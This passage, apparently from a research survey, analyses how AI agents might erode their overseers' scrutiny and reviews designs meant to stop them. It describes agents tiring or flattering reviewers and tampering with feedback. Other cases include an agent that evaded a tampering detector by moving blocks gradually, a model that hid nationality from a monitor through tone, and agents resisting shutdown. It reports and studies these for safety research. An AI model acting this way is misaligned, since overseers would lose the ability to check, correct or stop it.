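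Formenti assumes that players who fear their models are misspecified judge each action partly by how badly it would turn out if the truth were somewhat different. In one standard version of this, applied to the small model, the agent considers levels of scrutiny higher than it has observed, but gives less weight to those further from its estimate. Its best choice is then the same as under Hardt's penalty on large outputs, with a heavier penalty the less the agent trusts its model. This distrust can therefore protect a complacent overseer from much of the erosion, as Hardt's penalty did.

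But the agent is still no closer to learning k. It holds back in case scrutiny is higher than it expects, but acting boldly actually reduces scrutiny. If the agent learned this, it would lose its reason for caution.

Better feedback can help, since Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer combinations of actions that can persist as equilibria. For example, an agent that could see how long its overseer spent on each request would find it harder to keep believing that the two-hundredth gets as much attention as the first. Greater aversion to uncertainty can either add or remove equilibria. The theory concerns large anonymous populations, in which no player expects to change how a particular opponent will act later, so it leaves out much of what happens between one agent and one overseer.

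### Learners that find the influence anyway

The agent discussed so far chooses its actions by consulting a model of the overseer. Many training methods don't rely on such a model and instead reinforce whatever scores well. These methods can lead an agent to exploit its influence over the overseer even if it never forms a belief about that influence.

Krueger and colleagues tested when this happens. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its performance, and the incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Because a learner might ignore an incentive simply because it lacks ability, the researchers built two tests so simple that any learner able to detect the incentive should act on it.

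In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers that each average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The learner can therefore make its future task easier by guessing worse now.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1. The designers set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always defect and earn −0.5 per round, although constant cooperation would earn 0.

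In both tests, ordinary training almost never led learners to act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often sacrificed present performance for an easier future, even though the score they were trained on had not changed.

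Two mechanisms seem to be responsible. One is that the selection step compares results over a longer period than any single learner considers. When the researchers replaced this step with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the learners again exploited the incentive if the algorithm adjusted them by their total reward over several rounds, but not if the total covered only one round.

The other mechanism is correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its cooperation tends to coincide with the reward for its previous move. For this reason, a Q-learner that gave no weight to future rewards and had no selection step cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Making an agent ignore future rewards is therefore not enough to keep the incentive hidden.

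Krueger and colleagues could mostly hide the incentive again by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not yet exploit the incentive.

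A company that releases several versions of an agent and keeps the ones with the best results after a month is running this kind of selection. In the small model with k = −0.4, a version with a boldness of 1.77 earns 1.45 once its overseer has adapted, while a version with a boldness of 5/3 earns 1.39. Like whole-policy search, repeated selection would push boldness up until no scrutiny was left, even if every version treated scrutiny as fixed. The tests used learners with only one or two adjustable numbers, so they show that selection can reveal such incentives but not how often it does so in large models.

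### What an adaptable agent must know

There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents will not stay ignorant of their influence on overseers. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

Suppose an agent's records show that reviewers with short queues catch more mistakes. Short queues may make reviewers more careful, or careful reviewers may accept less work. The company then caps every queue. If short queues make reviewers more careful, all reviewers will become more careful and the agent can spend less time checking its own work. If they don't, it should keep checking as much as before. The old records fit both explanations, so an agent can't reliably choose well after such changes unless it knows which is true.

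The theorem makes this general. It considers an agent that is told what has changed and has to choose a policy without retraining. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that looks only at that variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The result holds under these conditions:

- The agent's regret, meaning the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one, is at most δ after every local intervention and every random mixture of them.
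- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so that there is something to adapt to.
- The agent's decision does not affect its payoff by changing the environment.

For almost all decision problems of this kind, an observer who knew the agent's policy after each change could reconstruct the causes and effects that matter to the agent's payoff. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. An imperfect agent's model may omit weak causal links.

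The third condition excludes the influence that a naive agent overlooks, so the theorem applies to how queues affect a reviewer's care but not to how the agent's own requests affect it. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that change their environment, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) comes closer, because it studies agents that can achieve many goals in an environment that their actions change. It shows how to recover a model of their actions' effects from their behaviour. It also proves that an agent interested only in its immediate reward can act optimally without learning those effects. If the overseer's fatigue is part of the environment's state, an agent with long-term goals would therefore have to learn about it, while a short-sighted one would not. An overseer who reacts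 to the agent's whole policy is harder to fit into this framework.

Both results show that an agent without a causal model must fail somewhere, but not that broad training will produce such a model. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. But failures give developers a reason to train the agent further. If an agent performs badly whenever its overseers are tired, a company that adds such cases to its training also gives the agent the data it needs to learn why.

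### Broad training and the grader

Language models already show signs of learning about whoever judges them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. They wanted to know how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. This is hard to see from ordinary behaviour because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that wants to please the grader acts just like one that wants to do the task.

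The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training because the model might have disbelieved the same information in a prompt or recognised a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

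| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. So the late version had not simply become easier to sway with any document.

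The trend may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such trend when it tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The difference could come from the model or from how it was trained.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits that accompanied high reward became more common, even though the reward took no account of them, and traits that accompanied low reward became rarer. Behaviour that happens to relax an overseer could spread in the same way if it tends to accompany approval.

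Varied training may favour attention to the grader in particular. If 10,000 training episodes all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in every episode, and so can a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the same episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward in only 100 episodes, while the general habit can still earn it in all 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures and predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

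However, a naive agent can care about its overseer and learn precisely what that overseer rewards while still treating it as fixed. If the graders in training are automated and don't get tired, even very broad training gives the agent no experience of a grader that changes in response to its actions. The agent may finish training with a strong motive to win approval, still falsely assuming that it can't influence its overseer.

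The agent could still correct the assumption by reading. The late version of o3 changed its behavior because of documents about a grader, without any experience of the preferences the documents described. Højmark and colleagues did not test documents about how graders change, but descriptions of approval fatigue are easy to find, and a language model might apply them to its own overseer. It would then learn about k, which the closed-minded learner could never do from its own records.

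### Why accidental ignorance is a weak safeguard

The false assumption is most likely to last in an agent that runs under nearly the same policy for months, has a model that can't represent the overseer's response, and is judged by its developers on short trials. It is least likely to last in an agent that has met many kinds of overseer, plans far ahead and was selected for its long-run results. The evidence for this second claim is less direct, because the causal theorem excludes the agent's own influence and Krueger and colleagues used toy learners. But commercial agents are becoming more like the second kind anyway, because broader training and longer-term planning make them more useful.

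As with whole-policy search, an agent that discovers it can influence its overseer becomes less bold if the overseer is watchful and bolder if the overseer is complacent. With k = −0.4, scrutiny disappears and the agent's payoff rises from 1.39 to 1.88, so a developer who watched only the payoff would see an improvement.

Safety should therefore not depend on an agent's accidental ignorance of how it affects its overseer. The developer may have no record of what kept the agent ignorant, and a change made for another purpose, such as comparing versions over a month instead of a day, could end that ignorance. Developers who want an agent to disregard its influence have to deliberately train it to do so, and test for this again whenever the training changes.

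## Agents designed to ignore their influence on the overseer

Several researchers have tried to design agents that give no weight to their effect on oversight, however much they know about it. Such an agent has no control incentive over its overseer, meaning that its objective gives it no reason to tire, flatter or evade the person who checks its work. Becoming more capable therefore does not make those tactics more attractive to it.

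Causal graphs provide a test for such designs. Farquhar and colleagues explain that an agent has a control incentive over a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to its payoff. A designer can break the chain by deleting the arrow from the agent's policy to the overseer's decision rule in the graph that the agent plans with. The agent then still responds to oversight but expects no gain from changing that rule. The arrow from the agent's action to the overseer's decision has to stay, because without it the agent would have no reason to avoid work that the overseer will reject.

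A naive agent's model lacks this arrow because the agent has a false belief about the world. A designed agent can know that the arrow exists and still not plan through it, much as a judge may foresee the political consequences of a ruling and apply the law regardless. More evidence could correct the naive agent's belief but would not change the designed agent's objective, which leaves the effect out. The designed agent can also still use what it knows for other purposes. For example, a developer could ask it how carefully the reviewer will read the two-hundredth request and get an accurate answer.

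### Compensating the agent for being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system whose overseer sits in a room with a finger on a detonator. A capable system that wanted to misbehave would first take control of the detonator or the overseer. If it valued being destroyed exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to take control of either, because doing so would add risk without any benefit. The system might still misbehave, but it would leave the detonator working.

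Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply this idea to an agent with a shutdown button. They start with two measures of success: N, for doing the ordinary task, and S, for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent's payoff is N. If somebody does, its payoff is S + f(a), where a is the action it took beforehand and

f(a) = (average N after a, if nobody presses) − (average S after a, if somebody presses).

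Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, shutting down properly is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that the overseer will stop the agent. Without compensation, the agent expects 6. Hiding a warning sign would reduce the value of finishing to 9 but cut the chance of being stopped to 10%. The agent would then expect 0.9 · 9 + 0.1 · 2 = 8.3, so it hides the sign. Simply raising the value of shutdown to 20 would backfire, because the agent would gain by provoking the overseer into pressing the button. With the compensation, being stopped is worth exactly as much as continuing, so the agent expects 10 if it does nothing and 9 if it hides the sign.

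Soares and colleagues prove that, before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the compensated agent behaves exactly like one that pursues N and believes nobody will press the button. That belief is a stronger assumption than the naive agent's, which expects shutdowns but thinks it cannot affect them. However, the compensated agent doesn't have to believe anything false. It shuts down when somebody presses the button, because nothing it does afterwards can change f(a).

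A 2025 proposal is meant to achieve a similar result without compensation. Developers would train an agent to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. The agent could prefer one way of spending the next ten minutes to another, but would have no preference between being stopped after ten minutes and after twenty. With some further conditions, this implies that the agent ignores how likely it is to be stopped at each point.

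### Planning in an edited world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives the agent two models. The "learning world" describes the agent's real situation, from which it gathers data. The "planning world" is built from what the agent has learned, but the designer has changed some of it. The agent finds the action that would work best in the planning world and performs it in the real world.

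Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal, through which people can replace its reward function when they find a mistake. The agent starts with a reward of 1 for each paperclip it makes. In one step, it can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An agent that plans with an accurate model enters the new function, because the reward in the next step is far larger than the 10 it gives up now. It would even fight the people guarding the terminal for a 1% chance of entering the function.

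In the edited planning world, the function currently in the terminal determines the reward at every later step, even if someone enters a new one. Entering a new function would therefore lose the agent 10 paperclips and gain it nothing, so the agent makes paperclips. In the real world, the terminal still works and the agent rereads it at each step, so a correction from its owners takes effect at once.

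By analogy, an overseen agent could learn an accurate response function and then plan as if the current level of scrutiny would last. In the small model, it would choose a = 2 − s, as a naive agent does, even though it knows k.

The edit removes only the direct incentive. Holtman describes a similar agent that has a stop button but plans in a simulated world where the button has no effect on it. The people in that world may still act differently if they can reach the button, so an agent that considers threatening them into making paperclips may predict that the threat will work better if it first blocks their access to the button. Holtman's partial remedy is an interlock that stops the agent when its expected reward exceeds a set limit, since a very high expected reward may mean that the agent has found a way to take control. Holtman does not think any mechanism can reduce the risk to zero,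 and recommends using several that are unlikely to fail together.

### Leaving out effects on a delicate part of the world

A path-specific objective makes a more selective edit. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. A reviewer's trust seems to fit, since nobody can specify how much trust is right in every case and a persuasive agent could abuse it. To train an agent to leave such a part alone, the designer proceeds as follows:

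1. Choose a default way for the agent to act.
2. Predict how the delicate part would develop if the agent acted that way.
3. Score each possible action by the payoff it would bring if the delicate part developed as predicted and everything else responded normally.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate and the default is that they stay where they are, the short path is worth nothing to the agent even if it pushes them, so it takes the long path.

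However, the agent still responds to changes it did not plan. In another version, it takes a random action a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. After an accidental push it takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful. It is less desirable in oversight, because an agent that had unintentionally exhausted its reviewer could then take risks that an alert reviewer would have stopped.

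The researchers also tested the method on a simulated content recommender, treating users' preferences, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate. Preferences changed more slowly than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. They still changed because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

The objective is difficult to estimate because, beyond a single step, no experiment can separate the effects that pass through the delicate part from the rest without further assumptions. A simulator can supply those assumptions, but a simulator of a reviewer's trust would have to be accurate enough to show what that trust would have been if the agent had acted differently.

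### Rating actions that the agent did not take

Designers can also change how the agent receives feedback during training, so that it isn't rewarded for influencing the overseer. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent performs one and asks the overseer to rate the other. The rating changes only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

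Suppose an agent can either work or flatter its overseer. With sound judgement, the overseer would rate work at 1 and flattery at 0, but being flattered adds 10 to the next rating the overseer gives. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, work is rated 1 and flattery 10, so the agent learns to flatter. Now suppose the agent picks the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, choosing work or flattery with equal probability each time. Flattery then inflates half of the ratings for each action. Work averages 6 and flattery averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

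The proof assumes that the agent's influence adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. A tired reviewer who gives everything a 10 would violate it, because the ratings would no longer distinguish good actions from bad. In the example, if one of the agent's two actions tired the reviewer, the gap between their average ratings would shrink from 1 to 0.5. The agent would still not learn to cause fatigue, but it would learn more slowly, and it would learn nothing from a permanently tired reviewer.

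An action that raises only its own rating is more dangerous. Suppose flattering the overseer raises the rating for flattery from 0 to 10 and leaves the rating for work at 1. If the agent flatters half the time, flattery averages 5 and is rated above work, but it averages below 1 if the agent flatters less than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that their method can withstand such actions if the actions are rare enough, but they do not prove it.

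The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback to the agent, so the agent could raise its score by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
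| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

(The two approval rows are for policy-gradient methods. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.)

Most of the improvement came from using approval and training on one step at a time, and the rest came from decoupling. The last row suggests that the remaining 6% was accidental, since moving the blocks could not help that agent. The results average only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human overseer would make more mistakes and might grow tired.

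The tampering detector missed no cases when checked on a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to tamper without triggering it in 46% of episodes, by moving each block a little at a time. The penalty's failure supports a warning by Soares and colleagues that if an agent has a reason to deceive its overseers, penalising deception gives it a reason to search for forms that the penalty misses. They would rather build an agent that never searches for them.

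### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Training on one step at a time is the core of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow, so if the agent's first step weakens the check on its second, the first step gets credit for the result. MONA trains each action only on

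immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's own forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were scored on correctness but not thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured score rose while its score on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code, even though both models received the same feedback at each step.

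In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely objected. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions. The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment, because the result was similar when the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality.

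Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no control incentive over later states and rewards, but does have one over the approval it is about to receive. Such a coding agent would gain nothing from tiring its reviewer early in the day to get a risky command through later, but it could still gain by describing its current command misleadingly. The researchers recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and using other methods to catch misbehaviour within a step.

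The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to steer that copy with the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. This requirement conflicts with evidence from Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistants served buyers much better when customers rated them after learning the outcome. Ratings based on outcomes correct an overseer's mistaken first impression, but they also reward any hidden way of producing an outcome that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval based on foresight for future systems whose methods people may not understand, and would deal with flattery separately. Liang and colleagues' approach seems better for a shopping assistant whose results a buyer can check.

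MONA does not guarantee that an agent will be short-sighted. It removes one reason training might produce longer schemes, but an agent may acquire a wider interest in approval another way. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, some learners that gave no weight to future rewards still sacrificed present reward for future gain. Højmark and colleagues' later version of o3 cared a great deal about what its grader rewarded. If a model like that came to value approval in general, it might plan for future approval even if its training had rewarded only one step at a time.

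### No reason to keep oversight working

An agent with no incentive to weaken oversight may also have no incentive to preserve it. Soares and colleagues show this with an agent that writes control software for construction machinery. Suppose leaving out the code that halts the machines on shutdown saves effort worth 0.01 but lowers the value of a shutdown by 1,000. The compensation for shutdown then rises by 1,000.01, so the agent expects to be 0.01 better off whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore leaves the code out, and would do so however small the saving and however large the damage.

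A coding agent could similarly reorganise a project's logs and break the one its reviewer relies on. It would give no weight to losing that log when planning the change, though it would not be trying to hide anything.

Soares and colleagues say that another version of indifference, also proposed by Armstrong, avoids this failure but leads agents to take bad gambles. They are also unsure what the right behaviour would be. An agent that put preserving its shutdown mechanism above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

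Holtman proposes changing the agent's surroundings instead. An agent that does not care about the signal from its input terminal might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, so its owners could put the terminal far from the factory and supply cheaper metal nearby. This works for dangers the designers foresee, but it does not cover other agents the first agent builds, which may have no stop button. Holtman describes that problem as unsolved.

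Approval-based methods have an advantage here. An overseer who wants the log to survive can give a high rating to an action that preserves it, and the agent then has a reason to take that action even if it doesn't value oversight for its own sake. This only works if the overseer notices that the log is at risk.

### Plans built on edited facts

An agent that plans with altered facts may choose badly in the real world. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10. Its compensation for being stopped equals the average payoff when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so that average is 10. The agent therefore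 builds the arm, although the arm cannot affect the coin.

A compensated coding agent could do something similar by acting alarmingly whenever its tests failed, so that the developer stopped it in exactly those cases. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might avoid this problem if it reasoned about what would have happened had nobody pressed the button, but they leave the details to later work. Armstrong's original paper recommended using an event with a constant probability, such as a quantum measurement. The probability that an overseer stops an agent they are watching can depend on what the agent does.

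Holtman's edited worlds can also mislead an agent. The simulated people in the planning world have no working terminal, so they may attack the agent because they can't correct it any other way. The agent could waste effort preparing for an attack that its real owners, who have a working terminal, would never need to make.

Some loss of performance is intended. In the ice cream example, the agent that takes the long path gets a reward of 1 instead of 10, and its designers regard this as correct because the reward leaves out the harm to the person. Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that overseers can't foresee, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder and understood only after the game. MONA's developers think this loss is probably not justified for current systems, whose misbehaviour people can usually detect and fix, but may become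 worthwhile for much more capable ones.

### Whether an overseer's attention is stable

None of these designs prevents unintended effects, so Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition for using path-specific objectives safely. The delicate part must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

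A reviewer's attention probably does not meet this condition. A coding agent whose only goal is to finish its task will still send requests, and the evidence on fatigue suggests that requests wear people down whether or not the agent intends it. Farquhar and colleagues expect stability in systems that designers can isolate or that already withstand competing pressures, such as people's political views. Reviewers are neither isolated from the agent nor used to hundreds of prompts a day. Rest may restore their attention, which would make it more stable from week to week than from hour to hour. An automated classifier is closer to stable, since its catch rate does not fall during a long session.

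In the small model, much depends on which level of scrutiny the agent plans with. In the table, an informed agent uses the true response function. A second agent plans with the latest level, as in Holtman's design, and a third always plans with a level of 1, which it would face if it took no risks.

| Scrutiny used in planning | Boldness, k = 0.5 | Actual scrutiny | Payoff | Boldness, k = −0.4 | Actual scrutiny | Payoff |
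|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True response function | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Latest level | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Level if the agent took no risks | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

When the overseer is complacent, an agent that plans with the latest level of scrutiny is safer than one that exploits the overseer's response, but scrutiny still falls by two-thirds, as it does with retraining. If the agent plans with a fixed default instead, scrutiny falls only to 0.6. A drawback is that the agent would not adjust if the overseer became stricter or more lenient for unrelated reasons. When the overseer is watchful, the fixed-default agent also takes the most risks of the three and earns nothing.

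Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, although a single example can show that a system is unstable. They also identify a harder case, in which the actions that best serve the agent's legitimate goal are the ones that cause harm. Their example is a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. An agent whose task requires many approvals is in a similar position. Even if it is indifferent to its reviewer's fatigue, it can tire the reviewer more the harder it works, so developers have to measure and limit that effect separately.

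## Agents that model the overseer's response

Developers could correct a naive agent by giving it the overseer's true response function. The agent would then forecast scrutiny accurately, even for policies it had never tried. But it might also behave worse, because it could also predict what it would gain by influencing the overseer.

### What the informed agent chooses

While scrutiny is above zero, an informed agent maximises a − (1/2 + k)·a², which is its payoff with the overseer's response included. With k = 0.5, it chooses a boldness of 0.5, compared with the naive agent's 2/3. Knowing how the overseer will respond therefore makes the agent more cautious, and the work the overseer has to check is less risky.

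With k = −0.4, the payoff is a − 0.1a² until boldness reaches 2.5, where scrutiny falls to zero. The payoff is still rising as boldness approaches 2.5, but beyond that point more boldness lowers it because scrutiny can't fall any further. The informed agent therefore chooses 2.5 and earns 1.875, while the naive agent earns 1.389, with scrutiny at 1/3.

Even if nobody checked anything, an agent would gain nothing by raising its boldness above 2. The informed agent continues to 2.5 because scrutiny is still 0.2 at a boldness of 2. The extra half unit of risky work lowers its direct payoff by 0.125 but reduces its loss from scrutiny by 0.4, so the agent does it only to make the overseer check less.

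Mild complacency is enough to cause this. The informed agent removes all scrutiny when k is −1/3 or lower, while retraining a naive agent does so only when k is −1/2 or lower. At k = −1/3, the naive agent leaves half of the original scrutiny, while the informed agent is twice as bold and leaves none.

The result also depends on the agent's objective. Suppose the agent counts harm to the developer, and each unit of risky work causes 2·(1 − s) of harm, because more mistakes get through as scrutiny falls. The table shows where each agent ends up when k = −0.4.

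| Objective | Agent | Boldness | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Naive | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Own payoff only | Informed | 2.50 | 0 |
| Own payoff minus harm | Naive | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Own payoff minus harm | Informed | 0.56 | 0.78 |

An agent whose objective includes a harm becomes more careful when it learns that its overseer is complacent. But developers rely on oversight partly because they cannot list every harm in advance, so they cannot assume that the agent's objective includes the ones that matter.

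### Learning, steering and performative power

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the split between learning and steering as a formula. If φ is the current model and θ is its replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from the distribution D. The first term measures learning and the bracket measures steering. The table applies the split to the small model, using payoffs instead of losses and starting from a scrutiny of 1.

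| Overseer | Agent | Payoff if scrutiny stayed at 1 | Change due to steering | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | Naive | 0.444 | −0.222 | 0.222 |
| k = 0.5 | Informed | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.250 |
| k = −0.4 | Naive | 0.278 | 1.111 | 1.389 |
| k = −0.4 | Informed | −0.625 | 2.500 | 1.875 |

With the complacent overseer, the informed agent's policy would have a negative payoff if scrutiny stayed at its starting level, so steering accounts for more than the whole payoff. But steering's share depends on which starting level is used. If developers measured from the naive agent's stable scrutiny level of 1/3, steering would account for only 0.833 of the 1.875. A company that compares each release only with the last one could therefore miss most of the steering.

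Performative power measures how far a system can move the people it acts on. Let z(u) be the data on person u as things stand, and z_f(u) what the data would be if the system took action f. Performative power is then

P = the largest value, over all permitted actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under some regularity conditions, a model that ignores its influence falls short of the performative optimum by at most a constant times P. A system with no performative power can gain only by learning, like a small firm that has to accept the market price. In the small model, if distance is measured as the change in scrutiny and k = −0.4, an agent whose boldness can reach 2.5 has a power of 1, enough to remove all scrutiny. Capping its boldness at 0.5 reduces its power to 0.2. Designers can therefore limit an agent's power by restricting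 its actions, even if they can't change how the overseer responds.

In a simple market model, a firm's performative power is greatest when it has a monopoly, and grows if it can personalise its predictions. Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave. By analogy, an agent that words each request for a particular reviewer probably has more power than one that uses a fixed form. The result about competition applies less well to agents, since a developer tired out by one coding agent is still tired after switching to another.

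Researchers have measured this kind of power in online search, using a browser extension that rearranged results. They found that consistently moving the top result down could divert as much as 66% of its traffic. The effect of any single action is a lower bound on P, because P is defined by the most effective action. A company could similarly assign two styles of request to different teams at random and compare how many planted dangerous commands each team catches. The comparison would be misleading if the teams picked up habits from each other, and a short trial would miss slow changes such as growing trust.

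### When the agent can change the judge

If an agent's objective depends on how much harm it does, someone has to judge that harm, and the agent may be able to change that person's judgement. Carroll and colleagues study this problem using a dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which the reward for an action depends on the person's cognitive state, which can change.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him the theories whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. The two versions of Bob prefer different policies. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

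They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views, and can still change the person |
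| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Cannot credit improvements on that course, and can still push the person off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Overlooks delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
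| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still move the person away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often permits nothing but inaction |

An agent that serves someone's initial wishes can have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every day at −10.

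Planning over a shorter period does not solve the problem either. It rules out slow forms of influence and makes others less worthwhile, but it also makes the agent ignore costs that come after that period. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later.

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, accepts a policy only if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved by the person's judgment in one state without becoming worse by their judgment in another. This allows influence that the person would welcome in all of those states, such as good teaching. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction.

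The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Some cases of oversight also seem easier than Bob's. A tired developer who approves a dangerous deletion will usually agree the next morning that it was a mistake, so it is reasonable to treat the rested developer's judgement as correct. But if a year of good work by the agent convinces a developer that reading every command is a waste of time, the developer would give the agent different instructions before and after that year, and could defend either set.

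### The overseer's decision as information

In an assistance game, an agent has a reason to seek its overseer's honest judgement. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines these games as ones in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot has to learn this from what the human does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can act without permission, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human approves exactly when U is at least 0, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

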